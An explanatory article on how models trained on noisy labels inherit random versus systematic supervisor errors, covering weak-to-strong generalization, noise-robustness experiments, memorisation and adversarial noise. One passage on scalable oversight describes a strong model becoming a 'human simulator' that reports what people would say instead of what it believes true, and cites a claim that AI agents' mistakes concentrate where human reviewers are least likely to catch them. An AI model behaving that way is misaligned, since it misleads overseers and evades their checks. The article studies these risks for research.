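# What Strong Learners Inherit from Random and Systematic Errors in Supervision

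## What makes an error in supervision random or systematic?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a model learns from examples that come with answers, called labels. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a person, a program or another model. Supervisors make mistakes, and researchers call the resulting wrong answers label noise. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites reported shares of wrong labels in real datasets from 8% to 38.5%.

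A model that learns from such labels (the student) sometimes becomes more accurate than its supervisor because the mistakes cancel out, and sometimes learns the mistakes along with everything else. Whether the student can predict the mistakes is a better guide to which happens than the number of mistakes, which predicts the outcome poorly. The student can learn an error that recurs on one recognisable kind of input as it would any other rule, but an error that could occur on any input gives it no pattern to learn.

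During training, the model takes an input and produces a probability for each possible label. A loss function measures the gap between those probabilities and the supplied label. The training program slightly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over a small batch of examples, then moves on to the next batch. Because the loss depends on the supplied label, whether or not it matches the correct answer, or ground truth, reproducing a supervisor's mistake lowers the loss just as well as reproducing a correct label.

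A student is stronger than its supervisor if it would do the task better after both had learned from ground truth. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the strong model's score after training on ground truth its ceiling. They argue that a weaker supervisor's labels can help such a student because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs the labels only to pick out the task. But wherever the supervisor is right, its labels fit both "give the correct answer" and "give the answer this supervisor would give" equally well, so only its mistakes distinguish the two tasks.

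### The distribution of labels given an input

Suppose a thousand people label the same blurry photograph of a truck, and 700 of them write "truck", 270 "automobile" and 30 something else. Those proportions are the distribution of labels given that input. Nobody collects a thousand labels per photograph in practice, so the distribution is an idealisation: the chance of each label, should this kind of supervisor label this input. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, build it from two parts. One is $m^*_k(x)$, the probability that the true class of input $x$ is $k$. The other is $\eta_{kj}(x)$, the probability that the supervisor writes $j$ when the truth is $k$. The chance of seeing label $j$ is then

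$$m_j(x) = \sum_k \eta_{kj}(x)\, m^*_k(x).$$

The standard types of error differ only in what $\eta$ depends on.

With **uniform** error, the probability that the supervisor writes a given label depends only on whether that label is right. With $c$ classes and an error rate of $\epsilon$, the supervisor writes the right label with probability $1-\epsilon$ and each wrong one with probability $\epsilon/(c-1)$. For example, if the supervisor sorts photographs into ten classes with a 20% error rate, each wrong label has a probability of about 2.2%, whatever the photograph shows.

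With **class-dependent** error, the probability of each wrong label depends on the true class. In an example from Song and colleagues, a supervisor is more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish. A fixed table of probabilities, with one row for each true class, fully describes these errors, so every dog in the dataset has the same chance of being mislabeled.

With **feature-dependent** error the individual input matters too, so that a small dog in bad light runs a higher risk than a large one in sunshine. (Other names are in use. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) has symmetric, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise for the same three things.)

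Uniform error is purely random, and systematic errors are mostly feature-dependent. Class-dependent error is partly random and partly systematic. A student that can recognise trucks can learn that they are often mislabelled, but it can't predict which ones will be.

Human labeling errors appear to depend on the features of the image. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with three workers per image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time. They confused trucks and automobiles at a rate of 25–30%, far above the rate for most other pairs, and statistical tests showed that fixed error rates for each class did not account for the pattern. The overlap between workers' mistakes is also evidence against uniform error. If the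 three workers had erred independently and equally often on every image, at least one of them would have been wrong on about 44% of images. The actual figure was 40%, so the mistakes were somewhat concentrated on particular images.

### Systematic for which student?

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant over repeated measurements or "varies in a predictable manner". Random error varies unpredictably. Neither definition specifies who is doing the predicting. That hardly matters for a thermometer, but what a student model learns from errors in its supervision depends on who can predict them.

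Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) show in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the same object can be random to one observer and structured to another, depending on their computing resources. They use the extreme case of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output follows exactly from a secret seed. Without the seed, no feasible computation can distinguish that output from coin flips. A weak model used as a supervisor is a milder case. A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so none of its errors is random in an absolute sense. They are random only for a student that cannot reproduce them. Burns and colleagues accordingly write that the structure of a weak model's errors "must be considered in relation to the particular strong model at hand".

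Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work this out exactly for a simple student, a linear regression. The true answer is a weighted sum of the input's $d$ features. The supervisor's weights are off by a fixed amount $\delta$, and each label also carries fresh noise with variance $\tau^2$. After training on $n$ examples, the student's expected squared error is

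$$\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. With ten features and $\tau^2 = 1$, the noise term is 0.1 at 111 examples and 0.001 at 10,011. The $\delta$ term does not contain $n$ at all, so no amount of data touches it.

If the student can use only some of the features, or a few fixed combinations of them, the part of the supervisor's error that correlates with what the student can detect stays in the formula as bias. The rest moves into the noise term, where more data removes it. Restricting the student therefore turns part of a systematic error into a random one, even though the supervisor and the labels are unchanged.

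The split is this clean only because Sudjianto and Burakov assume Gaussian features, but the point about correlation is still useful. If double negatives occur mostly in long questions, a student that cannot detect double negatives but can detect long questions will still learn some of the error. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a small example that shows how much the student's error can depend on what it can represent. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both of two imaginary worlds, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference between the worlds is whether the large part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction the student can represent.

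### Predictable errors and outvoted answers

Whether the student can predict an error is a different question from whether the correct label is still the most common label for that kind of input, though the two are easy to confuse.

An error can be predictable without harming the student's final answers. In the blurry truck example, a student may learn precisely that supervisors have trouble labeling blurry trucks. It will still answer "truck", because 70% of the labels on such photographs are "truck". The errors do distort its confidence, which will be near 70% even on a photograph that may leave no real doubt.

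Even uniform error, which makes no input riskier than any other, overwhelms the truth once its rate passes a tipping point. Oyen and colleagues put that point at $(c-1)/c$ for $c$ classes, or 90% for ten, because beyond it every wrong label is more common than the right one. If all the errors on a class go to a single other class, the tipping point drops to 50%.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turn the vote-counting into a quantity they call relative signal strength. For each input, it compares how far the top label leads in the noisy distribution with how far it leads in the clean one. Suppose an input certainly belongs to class 2 of three, and the supervisor labels it class 1 with probability 30%, class 2 with 60% and class 3 with 10%. Class 2 leads its nearest rival by 0.3 instead of 1, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. If the supervisor always chooses class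 3 instead, the strength is zero.

They then prove that weak but positive strength only slows learning. By their bounds, a strength of 0.3 requires roughly eleven times as many examples as a strength of 1. Where the strength is zero, however, no method that has only the noisy labels can avoid errors in the worst case. It will get half of those inputs wrong when there are two classes and nearly all of them wrong when there are many.

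Labels can be informative even when the most common label for an input is wrong. For yes/no tasks, *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires that, for every input, the rate at which true yeses are labeled "no" and the rate at which true noes are labeled "yes" add up to less than one. If those rates are 60% and 10%, the labels are still informative, because a "yes" label is four times as likely when the truth is yes as when it is no. But most true yeses are labeled "no", so a student that learns the most common label will get them wrong. Correcting this requires knowing the two rates, which the labels alone do not provide.

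### Two supervisors and 1,000 questions

Ada and Ben each label the same 1,000 true-or-false questions, and both get 800 right. Ada's 200 mistakes are slips of attention that could have happened on any question. Ben mislabels all 200 questions that contain a double negative, because he reads a statement like "it is not untrue that Paris is in France" as a denial.

People do misread double negatives. In 1993 the Roper Organization asked Americans whether it seemed possible or impossible that the Nazi extermination of Jews never happened, and 22% answered "possible". When Roper repeated the poll without the double negative, the figure was 1%, according to Perspectives' *Faulty Holocaust Poll Statistics Misleading*. Only a minority misread the question, so the public's error was milder than Ben's.

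Suppose an able student is trained on many thousands more questions labelled by Ada. (With only 1,000, a large network could memorise her slips.) Ada labels 80% of every kind of question the student can distinguish correctly, and neither the wording nor the topic predicts her slips. The student's best way to match her labels is therefore to answer every question correctly. The student ends up close to 100% accurate and agrees with Ada on 80% of new questions.

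A student of Ben's can match its supervisor much more closely than Ada's can. It learns to treat a double negative as a denial, so it agrees with Ben on everything and is 80% accurate. More data only reinforces the rule. Ben's student misleadingly looks like the better one. Its training loss falls almost to zero while the loss of Ada's student levels off higher, and anyone who tests each student against fresh labels from its own supervisor will wrongly prefer Ben's. Repeat labelling is more revealing. If Ada labels everything three times and her slips are independent, a majority vote raises her accuracy from 80% to about 90%, while Ben's stays at 80%.

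Suppose a less able student knows the facts and can tell which fact a question is about, but can't detect double negatives. If double negatives are spread evenly across topics, 80% of Ben's labels on any given fact are right, and his errors are random for this student. It learns the correct answer and gives it to double-negative questions too. It beats the abler student, though partly by luck, because two negatives cancel and ignoring them doesn't change the answer. If Ben's weak spot had been single negatives, a student unable to detect them would have got those questions wrong regardless of Ben's errors.

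The concentration of the errors also matters. If Ben's 200 mistakes are spread over 500 double-negative questions, 60% of the labels there are right. The able student can predict where he is likely to slip, but it still answers everything correctly. If the same 200 mistakes fall within 250 questions, 80% of the labels there are wrong. The student then gets all 250 wrong and scores 75%, which is worse than Ben.

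People who supervise a system more capable than themselves do not know whether their errors are random or systematic, because they lack ground truth on exactly the questions where their judgement fails. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, so a future student model could learn errors that a less capable one would average away. The fear is that the student will become a human simulator, a model that reports what a human would say instead of what the model itself represents as true. But a more capable student also has a better grasp of the correct answer, and the weak-to-strong experiments are an attempt to find out which effect is stronger.

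Collecting more human ratings corrects only random errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the human judge as a distribution over answers to each question. Enough sampling averages out the noise in that distribution, but where the judge is systematically wrong, the oversight procedure needs different questions. The pattern of errors may also change. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do safety research under optimisation pressure, their mistakes concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A low error rate among human raters is therefore not enough to make their labels safe to train on. Someone also has to find out where the errors fall and whether the model can detect that pattern.

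## How can a network learn the right answer when most labels are wrong?

Random mistakes made 20% of Ada's labels wrong, and her student still learned the right answers. Networks can also learn when far more of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on data in which almost nine labels in ten were wrong, and their best network still classified over 90% of new images correctly.

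Earlier studies had mostly created noise by overwriting correct labels, so a higher error rate also meant fewer correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping a fixed set of correctly labelled images and adding $\alpha$ randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. The random label could be any class, including the right one. The test images all had correct labels.

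On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 random labels for each clean one. On CIFAR-10, it stayed above 85% with 10 random labels for each clean one. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs in 1,000 classes, it stayed above 70% with 5 random labels for each clean one. The ImageNet test was more lenient than the other two, since an answer was right if the correct class was among the network's five best guesses.

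Larger networks tended to tolerate more noise. With 100 random labels for every clean one, a perceptron (the simplest kind of network, with no hidden layers) scored 40% on MNIST, while a four-layer convolutional network, a design suited to images, scored 91%. On CIFAR-10, a network with 101 layers lost accuracy more slowly as noise increased than networks with four or six. The networks differed in design as well as size, so these comparisons are weak evidence that size alone helps.

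### The correct label still wins the count

In the most diluted MNIST experiment, a handwritten 7 has 101 labels. One is certain to be "7", and the other 100 are spread evenly across the ten digits, about ten each. So "7" gets about 11 labels and every other digit gets about 10. Overall, 89% of the labels are wrong, just short of the 90% at which the correct label would no longer be the most common with ten classes.

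In the main experiments, the same image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. This repetition might have made the task easier than learning from 101 different images, because a network cannot memorise contradictory labels for the same image. Rolnick and colleagues tested this with 2,500 clean images, taking the noisy examples either from repeats or from unused MNIST images, and found essentially no difference. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the test with unused images cannot have exceeded 23 random labels per clean one.

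During training, each label pushes the network's parameters in the direction that would make that label more probable. This push is the gradient. For the image of a 7, ten labels push towards each digit, and one extra label pushes towards "7". Each push raises one digit's probability and lowers the others', so the ten pushes towards each digit roughly cancel, leaving the push from the extra "7".

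The size of the remainder is easy to work out. With the usual loss function, the average push on the network's scores for an image is the average label minus the current prediction:

$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,e + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,u - \hat{y}.$$

Here $e$ puts all the probability on the right class, $u$ spreads it evenly and $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction. An untrained network starts near $\hat{y} = u$, where the expression reduces to $(e-u)/(1+\alpha)$, which is the push from clean labels divided by $1+\alpha$. With 100 random labels per clean one, the push is still in the right direction but 1/101 as strong.

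The wrong labels cancel only on average, and the network trains on small batches. When $\alpha$ is 100, a batch of 128 images, the size in most of these experiments, contains on average 1.3 labels that are certain to be correct. The other 127 or so cancel imperfectly, and what remains can easily be larger than the signal from the correct labels. Larger batches should therefore help, and they did when Rolnick and colleagues varied the batch size from 32 to 256 on MNIST with noisy labels. They also simulated an infinite batch by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect on the loss. Accuracy then did not fall as $\alpha$ rose. This is the best evidence for cancellation, because the simulation kept the full weight of the wrong labels and removed only the random variation between batches.

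They describe the noise as shrinking the *effective* batch size. It also makes smaller training steps work better, which they confirmed on CIFAR-10.

Cancellation also requires enough data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correctly labeled images when each also came with 10 random labels (about 22,000 labels in total), and about 10,000 when each came with 50 (about 510,000 in total). With fewer images than this, accuracy was poor, and with many more, it improved little. Robustness to massive label noise therefore depends on having a great deal of data. For the same total number of labels, clean labels always worked better.

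### Errors that favour one wrong class

Real mistakes seldom spread evenly over the wrong answers, so Rolnick and colleagues ran a second MNIST experiment with 20 noisy labels per clean one and a parameter $\delta$ that sets how unevenly the errors are spread. At $\delta = 0$ the errors are uniform, so of every 21 labels on a 7, about three are "7" and about two are each of the other digits. At $\delta = 1$ the most common wrong digit is as frequent as the correct one. In between, $\delta$ measures how far the frequency of the most common wrong digit is above chance, as a fraction of how far the correct digit's frequency is.

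They chose the favourite wrong digit in three ways: the one that networks most often confuse with the true digit, the one they least often confuse with it, or one at random. The choice made little difference, although errors towards random digits did slightly more harm than errors towards confusable ones. In all three versions, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until $\delta$ was nearly 1. The networks needed only a small lead for the correct label to stay robust, and they lost that robustness when the lead vanished.

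These errors were class-dependent, not feature-dependent: a sloppy 7 was as likely to become a 1 as a neat one.

### The price in data

Computer scientists worked out the two-class version of this problem long before deep learning. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs official who must learn to recognise smugglers on sight. During training, the official sees each traveller and then the result of a search. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or someone has hidden goods in an innocent traveller's luggage. Each result is wrong with the same probability $\eta$, independently of the others. The official has $N$ candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest search results.

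Suppose a rule misjudges a fraction $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a search result when the rule is wrong and the search right, or the other way round, which happens at the rate

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has $d = 0$, so it disagrees with a fraction $\eta$ of the results. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, every worse rule disagrees more often. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the noise leaves the whole ranking of the rules unchanged, even if none of them is perfect. The official does not need to know the noise rate in advance, because the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of it.

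The noise narrows the gaps between the rules' scores. With perfect searches, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers scores 10 percentage points below the correct rule. At a 30% flip rate the gap is 4 points, and at 45% it is only 1.

The uncertainty in a measured rate shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting a gap one tenth the size takes 100 times the data. The data cost therefore grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That is 6.25 times at a 30% flip rate and 100 times at 45%. In the version Diochnos proves, the official needs at most

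$$\frac{2}{t^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{p}$$

examples to find a rule with error below $t$, with a chance of failure of at most $p$. For 1,000 rules, a 5% error and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 61,000 examples at 30% noise and 980,000 at 45%.

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that no learning method can avoid the factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ in the number of examples it needs, even with access to quantum data. Angluin and Laird showed that computing time can also be an obstacle, because finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable even when the rules are very simple.

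The formula fits the MNIST thresholds surprisingly well. With two classes, adding $\alpha$ random labels per clean one makes $1-2\eta$ equal to $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total number of labels needed grows as $(1+\alpha)^2$. Only one label in $1+\alpha$ is guaranteed to be clean, so the number of clean images needed should grow as $1+\alpha$. The formula therefore predicts that going from 10 random labels per clean one to 50 requires 4.6 times as many clean images. Rolnick and colleagues measured a factor of 5. Digits come in ten classes and a neural network is not a list of rules, so the close match is partly luck, but the theory would lead us to expect roughly linear growth.

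A proof for deep networks came later. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, consider $c$ classes and uniform errors at a rate $\epsilon$. If $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$ for some input, the probability of seeing the label $k$ is

$$q_k = \left(1-\epsilon-\frac{\epsilon}{c-1}\right)p_k + \frac{\epsilon}{c-1}.$$

The bracket is positive whenever $\epsilon$ is below the tipping point of $(c-1)/c$. The noise then shrinks the differences between the classes but keeps their order, so the class with the highest $p$ also has the highest $q$. A network that learns the label probabilities accurately will therefore pick the same top class as one that learned from ground truth. Other researchers had already proved that certain deep networks learn such probabilities accurately as the data grows without limit, and Priebe and colleagues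 combined the two results.

"Without limit" is a big assumption, and the result also requires conditions on how the networks start and how long they train. But the practical evidence points the same way. Priebe and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without enforcing those conditions, and accuracy declined very slowly until the share of wrong labels approached 90%. When all the wrong labels for each class named the same other class, accuracy held up until the share reached about 50%.

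All of this theory applies only if the error rate is the same for every input, or at least below the tipping point on each one. Angluin and Laird give a small example where the error rate averages 49.2% but is 60% on one input, and the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is the wrong one.

### When the network memorises the mistakes

A network can also lower its loss by memorizing each wrong label. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but scored about 10% on new images, the same as guessing. A network trained on ImageNet fitted 95% of about a million random labels. Training on random labels did not take much longer than training on the real ones.

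Zhang and colleagues also corrupted only part of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks again fitted all the training labels, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. These results need not conflict with those of Rolnick and colleagues, because the set-ups differ in two ways. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, more noise meant fewer clean labels, and each image had a single label that the network saw repeatedly. With one label per image, wrong labels can cancel out only across similar images, and only as long as the network treats those images alike. A network with enough parameters can eventually tell every training image apart and fit each label separately.

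Networks usually learn simple patterns before they memorise noise, as Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to gradient cancellation, in which the gradients from mislabelled examples counteract each other early in training while those from shared patterns add up.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, observed the switch in a small language model they trained from scratch to add four-digit numbers. Of the 40,000 training examples, 5% had wrong sums. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct sum on nearly all of the mislabelled examples, although it had never seen those sums. From about step 5,000 it began to give the wrong sums it had been shown, and by the end it reproduced nearly all of them while still adding new numbers almost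 perfectly. When Du and colleagues read out the model's intermediate layers on the mislabelled examples, they could often find the correct answer there, before the last layer replaced it with the memorised one. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where accuracy on clean and mislabelled problems rose together at first and then diverged.

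Networks don't always learn patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and found that the networks initially fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones. A similar test on MNIST gave the same order. Liu and Lu computed each update from the whole training set, and they suggest that this can give a mislabelled example more influence on the update than a clean one. Anyone who plans to stop training before memorisation sets in would need to check which order applies.

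When Liu and Lu trained a network on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong, its accuracy on new sums fell sharply. But the correct rule for modular addition has a known form, built from periodic waves, so they could filter each neuron's weights to keep only its dominant wave. The filtered network was almost perfectly accurate. The original network had therefore learned the rule, but the parameters that stored the wrong labels were masking it. The filter works only because the researchers knew the form of the rule. A general method that sorted neurons into "rule" and "memory" groups recovered much less.

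The evidence is mixed on whether bigger networks do better. In Liu and Lu's experiments, test accuracy dipped around the size at which a network could just fit all the noise, then improved or held steady as networks grew further. Arpit and colleagues found that larger networks did better on noisy versions of MNIST. They suggest that spare capacity lets a network store the noise without disturbing what it has learned about the real data. But they saw no relationship between size and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels.

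### Random errors in fine-tuning

Language models usually learn a new task through fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on a large body of text trains further on a smaller set of labelled examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes a direct test with randomly flipped labels, using the task of classifying customer reviews as positive or negative. The accuracies were as follows.

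| Model | Parameters | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 7 billion | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With 20% of labels wrong, every model lost less than four points. At 40%, where the classical formula multiplies the data requirement by 25, losses ranged from 9 to 37 points. The largest model lost the least, but the middle one did worse than the smallest. All of GPT-2's parameters were also trained, while the other two models were trained only through small add-on modules. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels wrong than with clean labels, so small differences in the table mean little.

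Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a language model of 395 million parameters on 2,818 examples to choose among listed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. With clean labels, the model was 86.9% accurate. Replacing 10% of the labels with random wrong options made no detectable difference, but replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, and replacing 40% lowered it by 8.7. A simple word-counting classifier lost 19.5 points at 40%.

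They estimated that the 2,818 examples with 20% noise were worth about 1,098 clean ones, or 39% as many. The two-class formula gives 36%. Many of the questions had more than two options and the estimate rests on a single run, so the match supports the formula only to within an order of magnitude.

Khan and Misri also tried errors that always went to one confusable option. At the same 20% rate, these lowered performance by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as uniform errors did, even though the correct label was still by far the most common. In the MNIST experiment, lopsided errors had made almost no difference. The results probably differ because of the amount of data, since a lead that would be decisive over tens of thousands of examples can disappear by chance when an option has only a few dozen.

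### The top answer and the sampled answer

So far "accuracy" has meant how often the network's most probable answer is correct. But the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match those of the noisy labels. Under Priebe and colleagues' formula, the label probabilities in the most diluted MNIST experiment are about 11% for the correct digit and 10% for each of the others. A program that outputs the most probable digit can still be right over 90% of the time, while one that drew a digit at random according to those probabilities would be right about 11% of the time.

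The distinction rarely comes up with image classifiers, because they output the top answer. Language models often sample, drawing each word or part of a word at random from the predicted probabilities. If Ada's student has learned from her labels perfectly, it gives the right answer a probability of 80%. Its top answer is right on every question, but if it samples, it is wrong 20% of the time, as often as Ada. It would then agree with her on only 68% of new questions, because its errors are independent of hers.

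Khan and Misri's measurements show the effect. After training with 40% noise, their model's top answer was right 78% of the time, but the model gave that answer an average probability of only about 54%. When trained on clean labels, the model had been somewhat overconfident. Some of the drop may come from the training program's final adjustment of the model's confidence, which also used noisy labels.

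Many systems sharpen the probabilities before sampling by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the student's odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, and its error rate falls from 20% to about 6%. Even small error rates add up over a long answer. If each of twenty steps has an independent 5% chance of a slip, only 36% of answers contain no slip. On questions with short answers, drawing many complete answers and keeping the most common one removes most random slips. But two correct essays or programs seldom match word for word, so counting votes among them requires some other way to decide which ones agree.

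## What does a network learn when the errors follow a pattern?

The lopsided errors that networks tolerated on MNIST were equally likely on every image of a given digit. Human mistakes tend to cluster on particular inputs, which can push those inputs past the tipping point even when the overall error rate is low. Oyen and colleagues tested how much this clustering matters by training classifiers with the same share of wrong labels arranged in different ways.

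For class-dependent errors, they showed that the tipping point depends on how many wrong classes share the errors. If the errors on each class spread evenly over $s$ other classes, the correct label stays the most common until the error rate reaches $s/(s+1)$. This threshold is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two and 83% for five.

### Where the wrong labels fall

With feature-dependent errors, each input has its own tipping point. Suppose an input belongs to class $k$ with probability $m^*_k$ and to the runner-up class $j$ with probability $m^*_j$, and the supervisor changes a fraction $p$ of the $k$ labels to $j$. The most common label switches to $j$ when

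$$(1-p)\,m^*_k < m^*_j + p\,m^*_k, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{m^*_k - m^*_j}{2m^*_k}.$$

For a photograph that clearly shows a truck, $p$ has to exceed 50% before the student switches to the wrong answer. For a blurry one that shows a truck with probability 55% and an automobile with probability 45%, a little over 9% is enough. The switch does little harm on the blurry photograph, where the student's accuracy falls from 55% to 45%, but on the clear one the student goes from always right to always wrong. Oyen and colleagues conclude that the most damaging errors are those that label the clearest examples of a class as the runner-up.

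The same formula gives an upper bound on the lost accuracy. Changing the student's answer on an input lowers accuracy by $m^*_k - m^*_j$ and requires wrong labels amounting to at least half of that. A student that learns the most common label for every input therefore loses at most two points of accuracy for each percentage point of wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, it can lose between 0 and 20 points, depending on where the wrong labels fall.

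Oyen and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, using a small network and points in a plane from up to ten classes, with 100 training points per class. When errors were concentrated on the clearest points, error rates of 10% and 20% lowered accuracy markedly. The network tolerated the same rates well when errors were uniform or class-dependent. In another version, every point was equally likely to be mislabeled, and only the choice of wrong label depended on the features. The results were then statistically indistinguishable from those for class-dependent errors, so the damage came from some points being more likely to be mislabeled than others.

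The effect was much smaller on real photographs. For CIFAR-10, the researchers based the errors on how visually similar each image was to the typical image of another class. They trained networks with four methods designed to cope with wrong labels, including MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, and CleanLab, which removes examples that look mislabelled. At a 20% error rate, feature-dependent errors never reduced performance by more than two points compared with class-dependent ones, and with one of the methods they did slightly less harm.

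Accuracy under the two kinds of error diverged at higher rates. With 40% of labels wrong and each class's errors split between two other classes, MixUp reached 86.3% accuracy under class-dependent errors and 78.3% under feature-dependent ones. At 60%, CleanLab reached 73.1% and 56.9%. But when all of a class's errors went to a single other class, the order at 60% reversed, with MixUp scoring 12.3% under class-dependent errors and 41.8% under feature-dependent ones. This happened because a class-dependent rate of 60% puts every image past the 50% tipping point, while a feature-dependent rate that averages 60% leaves some images below it.

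Small amounts of feature-dependent error are therefore dangerous mainly when they fall on otherwise easy inputs. The errors on the photographs probably fell mostly on images that already resembled another class, where the network had less accuracy to lose. Even on artificial data, the difference between the two kinds of error seemed to shrink when the researchers used more dimensions and more classes.

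### Mistakes that people actually made

In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) used human labelling errors instead of artificial ones. They took 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and crowd workers had later labelled the words again. They treated the experts' labels as ground truth and swapped in workers' labels that disagreed.

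They did this in three ways: drawing dissenting labels at random, using all of one worker's dissenting labels before moving on to the next, and taking the workers' majority vote wherever it differed from the experts. For comparison, they made versions with uniform and class-dependent errors. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on each version at error rates of up to 20%.

The model's agreement with the experts stayed high throughout with uniform and class-dependent errors, but fell steadily as the rate of human errors rose. For the most realistic kinds of human error, its score on test data containing the same kind of error appeared to rise as its agreement with the experts fell.

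Two of their datasets show how misleading such a test can be. In one, 5% of the labels were individual workers' mistakes. In the other, every label was the workers' majority vote, which matched the experts on only 79.5% of words. Models trained on the two datasets both scored 89.3% on test labels from the same kind of supervisor as their training labels. But the first model scored 92.8% against the experts' labels, while the second scored 82.0%.

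So the second model was only 2.5 points more accurate than the majority vote it was trained on. Ada's student, whose supervisor was about as accurate as that vote, would have come close to 100%. Like Ben's student, the second model agreed with its supervisors more often than it was right. Some disagreements between workers and experts may be about grammatical conventions rather than mistakes, but the model learned the workers' version in either case.

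Human errors were also harder to distinguish from correct labels by the trained model's loss, which is usually high on a label that doesn't fit what the model has learned. Chong and colleagues measured the distance between the losses on wrong and correct labels. It was 5.6 for uniform errors, 5.2 for class-dependent errors and 2.3 for the majority vote's mistakes. In a set of film reviews, the distance was 2.7 for real labelling mistakes and 5.0 for uniform errors. The majority vote's mistakes therefore behaved much more like real errors than the artificial ones did.

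### Two worlds with the same labels

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li proved a limit that no learning method can beat when errors follow the worst possible pattern. In their model, an adversary who knows the true rule replaces each training example with probability $\eta$ and can substitute anything, including a made-up input.

The customs official now wants a rule that misjudges fewer than 10% of travellers. Suppose 10% of travellers carry violin cases, and the only open question is whether these travellers are all smugglers or all innocent. The official has 1,100 search records. A corrupt clerk has replaced 100 of them, chosen at random, with invented records of violin carriers, each showing the wrong result. The other 1,000 records are genuine and include about 100 violin carriers.

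The official therefore sees records of 100 violin carriers with contraband and 100 without. If the truth were the other way round, the clerk would have invented the opposite results and the records would look the same, so no amount of data or computing power can distinguish the two cases.

In general, if the inputs in question make up a share $\epsilon$ of the total, genuine records of them arrive at the rate $(1-\eta)\epsilon$ and invented ones at the rate $\eta$. The two are equal when

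$$\eta = \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}.$$

To guarantee an error below $\epsilon$, the corruption rate must stay below $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, or about 9.1% for an error of 10%. Under the random noise that Angluin and Laird studied, a learner could reach the same accuracy with almost half of the labels wrong.

Kearns and Li also proved that, given enough data, picking the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples achieves an error below $\epsilon$ whenever the corruption rate is below $\epsilon/4$. A dataset with fewer than 2.5% of its examples corrupted can therefore produce a student with an error below 10%, whatever form the corruption takes. However, the student's error may grow in proportion to the corruption rate. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that in several adversarial models, no learner can achieve an error much below that rate.

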